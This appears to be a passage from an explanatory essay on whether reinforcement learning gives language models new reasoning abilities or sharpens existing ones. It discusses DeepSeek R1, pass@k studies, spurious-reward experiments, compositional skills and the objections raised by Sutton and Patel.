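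Attempts to copy R1 support Yao's emphasis on the starting point. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two models built from the same pretrained network with 32 billion weights. One scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after RL alone, and the other scored 72.6% after training on R1's worked solutions. Xiaomi's RL-only model scored 56.4% with 7 billion weights, starting from a base the company had pretrained for reasoning. The companies' RL methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but a network's size clearly isn't a good measure of how well prepared it is for RL.

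### Does the skill carry over?

Yao's phrase can mean that one method now works on many tasks, or that a model trained on some tasks gets better at others. DeepMind's Atari agents were general only in the first sense, but Yao claims both for language models. He writes that the next OpenAI reasoning model might improve by 30% on a task nobody had specifically targeted.

DeepSeek's results are mixed on this. It also made V3, a conventional chatbot, from the same pretrained network as R1-Zero and R1, which allows a comparison of different training on one base:

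| Test (score in %) | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |

R1-Zero was far better than V3 at contest mathematics, but far worse at following instructions and editing code. It was worse at following instructions than even the pretrained network, which scored 58.6%. RL on programming contests also led to almost no improvement in repairing real software. R1 regained broader abilities when DeepSeek added other kinds of training.

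Some of what R1 learned also transferred. It beat V3 on multiple-choice questions about the humanities and social sciences, which surprised DeepSeek's researchers, who suggested that longer reasoning helped the model understand the questions. R1 also solved 75% of the problems on AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, so it hadn't simply memorised the 2024 problems. But new problems from the same contest are a modest test of transfer, much like CoinRun's new levels, which came from the same generator as its training levels.

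Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on R1's solutions. Most were no better than the original. Two improved on AIME 2024 but showed no significant gain on AIME 2025, and only one improved reliably across the tests.

Several practitioners think that even the largest models still generalise poorly. In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, said that models generalise far worse than people. He suspected that developers choose RL tasks with public tests in mind. He compared the models to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but may have a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100 hours. Jerry Tworek, who helped to lead the work on o1 and left OpenAI in January 2026, has said that RL makes models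 very good at the tasks developers train them on, but that the gains fade on other tasks.

These views don't really contradict Yao's account of the method. A company that can build an environment and a check for almost any task can give a model almost any skill, though if each skill transfers poorly, the company will have to keep building environments.

### Base models that catch up

The dispute over what RL adds began with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO had reported that RL raised a model's score on one attempt but not over many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using problems in mathematics, programming and image understanding.

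The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew to the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at $k = 128$.

A base model that succeeds 1% of the time looks hopeless on one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. RL can raise such a rate a great deal on some problems and lower it on others. Here is an invented example with two problems:

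| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 1% | 80% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0.05% |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 92% | 56% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at problems it rarely solves. A group of eight answers to such a problem will usually contain no right one, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes its answers more alike, so it tries fewer unusual approaches. Yue and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) tended to fall during training, even as the share solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose.

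"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that the reasoning seen after RL is already present in the base model, and that RL only makes the model use it more often. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, let a model solve problems that its base couldn't.

Even if they are right, RL is useful because it can make a model do reliably what it would otherwise do only once in a hundred attempts. Someone who asks a question usually can't check 256 answers to find the good one, and taking the most common answer often doesn't help much. When DeepSeek sampled GPT-4o 64 times on each AIME problem and took a vote, the score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

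### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k also counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

The researchers proposed counting an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained by RL scored higher than its base model for every $k$ up to 1,024.

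They also explained how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions reason correctly, and these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty solutions reach it 10% of the time. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is about +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning. Faulty solutions that happen to reach the right answer are still rewarded, but on average faulty reasoning becomes less likely. This holds whenever correct reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to give the right answer.

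The argument shows that RL can favour sound reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because the model has to produce some of it before RL can reinforce it. Yue and colleagues had also anticipated the complaint about luck. They read the base model's solutions to school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for 5 of 6. They reported the same pattern on programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL-trained model kept its lead on a newer programming test, so the results depend on the model and the test.

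### Longer training and combined skills

The RL runs may have been too short. "ProRL" (2025), from Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the trained model found solutions that the starting model never found, however often it was sampled. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training lowered the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

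Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how strengthening old skills could produce a new one. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If RL raises each step to 70%, the model solves it about 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). The model can now sometimes solve a problem it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

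They tested this with four invented systems of symbols. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two strings position by position, starting again at A after Z, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB. They used GRPO to train models with 3 to 12 billion weights on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chain together two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60% on those.

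The experiment is good evidence that practice on short problems can help with longer ones. Some of the improvement may come from learning the tasks' conventions, since rewards started near zero and rose sharply within 100 steps. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some operations they had mastered, because GRPO maximises the average reward and doesn't protect each skill separately.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so Wang and colleagues could easily count the problem as beyond it. Given 1,024 attempts, it would probably succeed at least once, and Yue and colleagues could say it had already been able to solve the problem.

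For agents, this difference in definition matters less than reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error in only 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds in 90% of attempts. So even if RL only improved skills a model already had, it could still turn a chatbot into an agent that can finish a day's work.

But sharpening can't help with a step that the model almost never gets right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that RL often needs a base model that already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this with a controlled experiment in which RL extended models' abilities to problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, but failed in contexts that pretraining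 had hardly covered. Cai and colleagues got further by showing models a few of a teacher's solutions before RL. Pretraining therefore gives RL a starting point and limits how far RL can easily go.

### Random rewards

A stranger result cast doubt on many of the open experiments. In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues at the University of Washington and elsewhere trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model from Alibaba, with rewards that were random or given for wrong answers. Random rewards raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards, and rewarding wrong answers worked about as well as random rewards.

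Random rewards in GRPO do not, on average, favor one answer over another. Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. With a 20% limit on relative increases in probability, a token at 1% gets no credit for rising above 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, which happened to give better answers, and training made it do so more often. When the researchers removed the clipping, random rewards brought no reliable gain.

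The same rewards did little or nothing for most models from other families, such as Llama. "Reasoning or Memorization?" (Wu et al., 2025) gave another reason to distrust the Qwen results. When given the first part of a problem from the same test set, the Qwen model could often complete the wording exactly, so its pretraining data probably included the problems.

The finding shows that a higher score after RL on a Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, though it doesn't show that rewards are generally irrelevant. It also matters for the pass@k dispute, because Yue and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models. A base model that was trained on a problem may well produce the answer at least once in 256 attempts. To rule this out, experimenters need random-reward controls, several model families, and problems written after pretraining,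 as well as the repeated runs that deep RL needed in 2017.

### Small models and private training runs

Wen and colleagues point out that most of the open studies use models with at most 32 billion weights because RL is expensive. R1-Zero started from a network about 20 times that size, which may have had a larger number of rare but useful behaviors to build on, and its training was much longer than most academic runs. The pass@k results might therefore apply only to short training on weak models, or they might hold at any scale.

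OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their leading models and don't release the pretrained versions. Nobody outside OpenAI can sample the pretrained network behind o1 or GPT-6 Astra 256 times to see whether it could already solve the problems that the finished model solves. Even with full access, researchers would struggle to separate the effects of pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the vast and uncontrolled collections of data used in pretraining. Experiments on small invented worlds avoid the problem, but they can't show what happens in a model trained on most of the internet.

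### Sutton's objection, and Patel's

Some of the strongest dissent comes from people who believe in RL. In their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that learning from human data was approaching its limits, and that the next agents should learn mostly from their own actions over months or years. They wanted the agents' rewards to come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. They cited AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL.

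Sutton went further that September on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. He argued that without a goal no action is right or wrong, so the model has no useful prior knowledge for RL to build on. He expected systems that learn directly from experience to overtake language models, and saw this as another instance of his bitter lesson.

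The evidence is against him on the narrower point about prior knowledge. R1-Zero improved so much on AIME because it started from a model that could already solve some of the problems. A network with random weights would hardly ever have earned a reward. His forecast is harder to test, because the bitter lesson allows human knowledge to help at first. AlphaZero did eventually do without human games, but an agent learning to do office work doesn't have exact rules or millions of practice games that are easy to run.

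Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, disagreed with his view that imitation was a dead end and saw it as sensible preparation for RL. But he shared Sutton's concern that language models don't keep learning after release. Yao similarly writes that a software engineer gets faster as she learns her company's code, while an agent can fix fault after fault in the same code without becoming more familiar with it.

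In December 2025 Patel used this to argue against expecting much from more RL. Laboratories were paying for environments in which to train models to use particular tools, such as web browsers and spreadsheets. He reasoned that this training would soon be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. If they weren't, AGI was not close, because no company could train a model in advance for every task in every workplace. He also thought that people were basing their confidence in RL on the well-measured returns to pretraining, although the public evidence on RL was much thinner, and he cited Ord's estimates of RL's cost.

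Patel's argument is weaker if practice on enough tasks produces a general ability to learn new ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the CoinRun experiment with office work. They would train models on ten, a hundred and a thousand programs, then test each model on programs that none of them had used.
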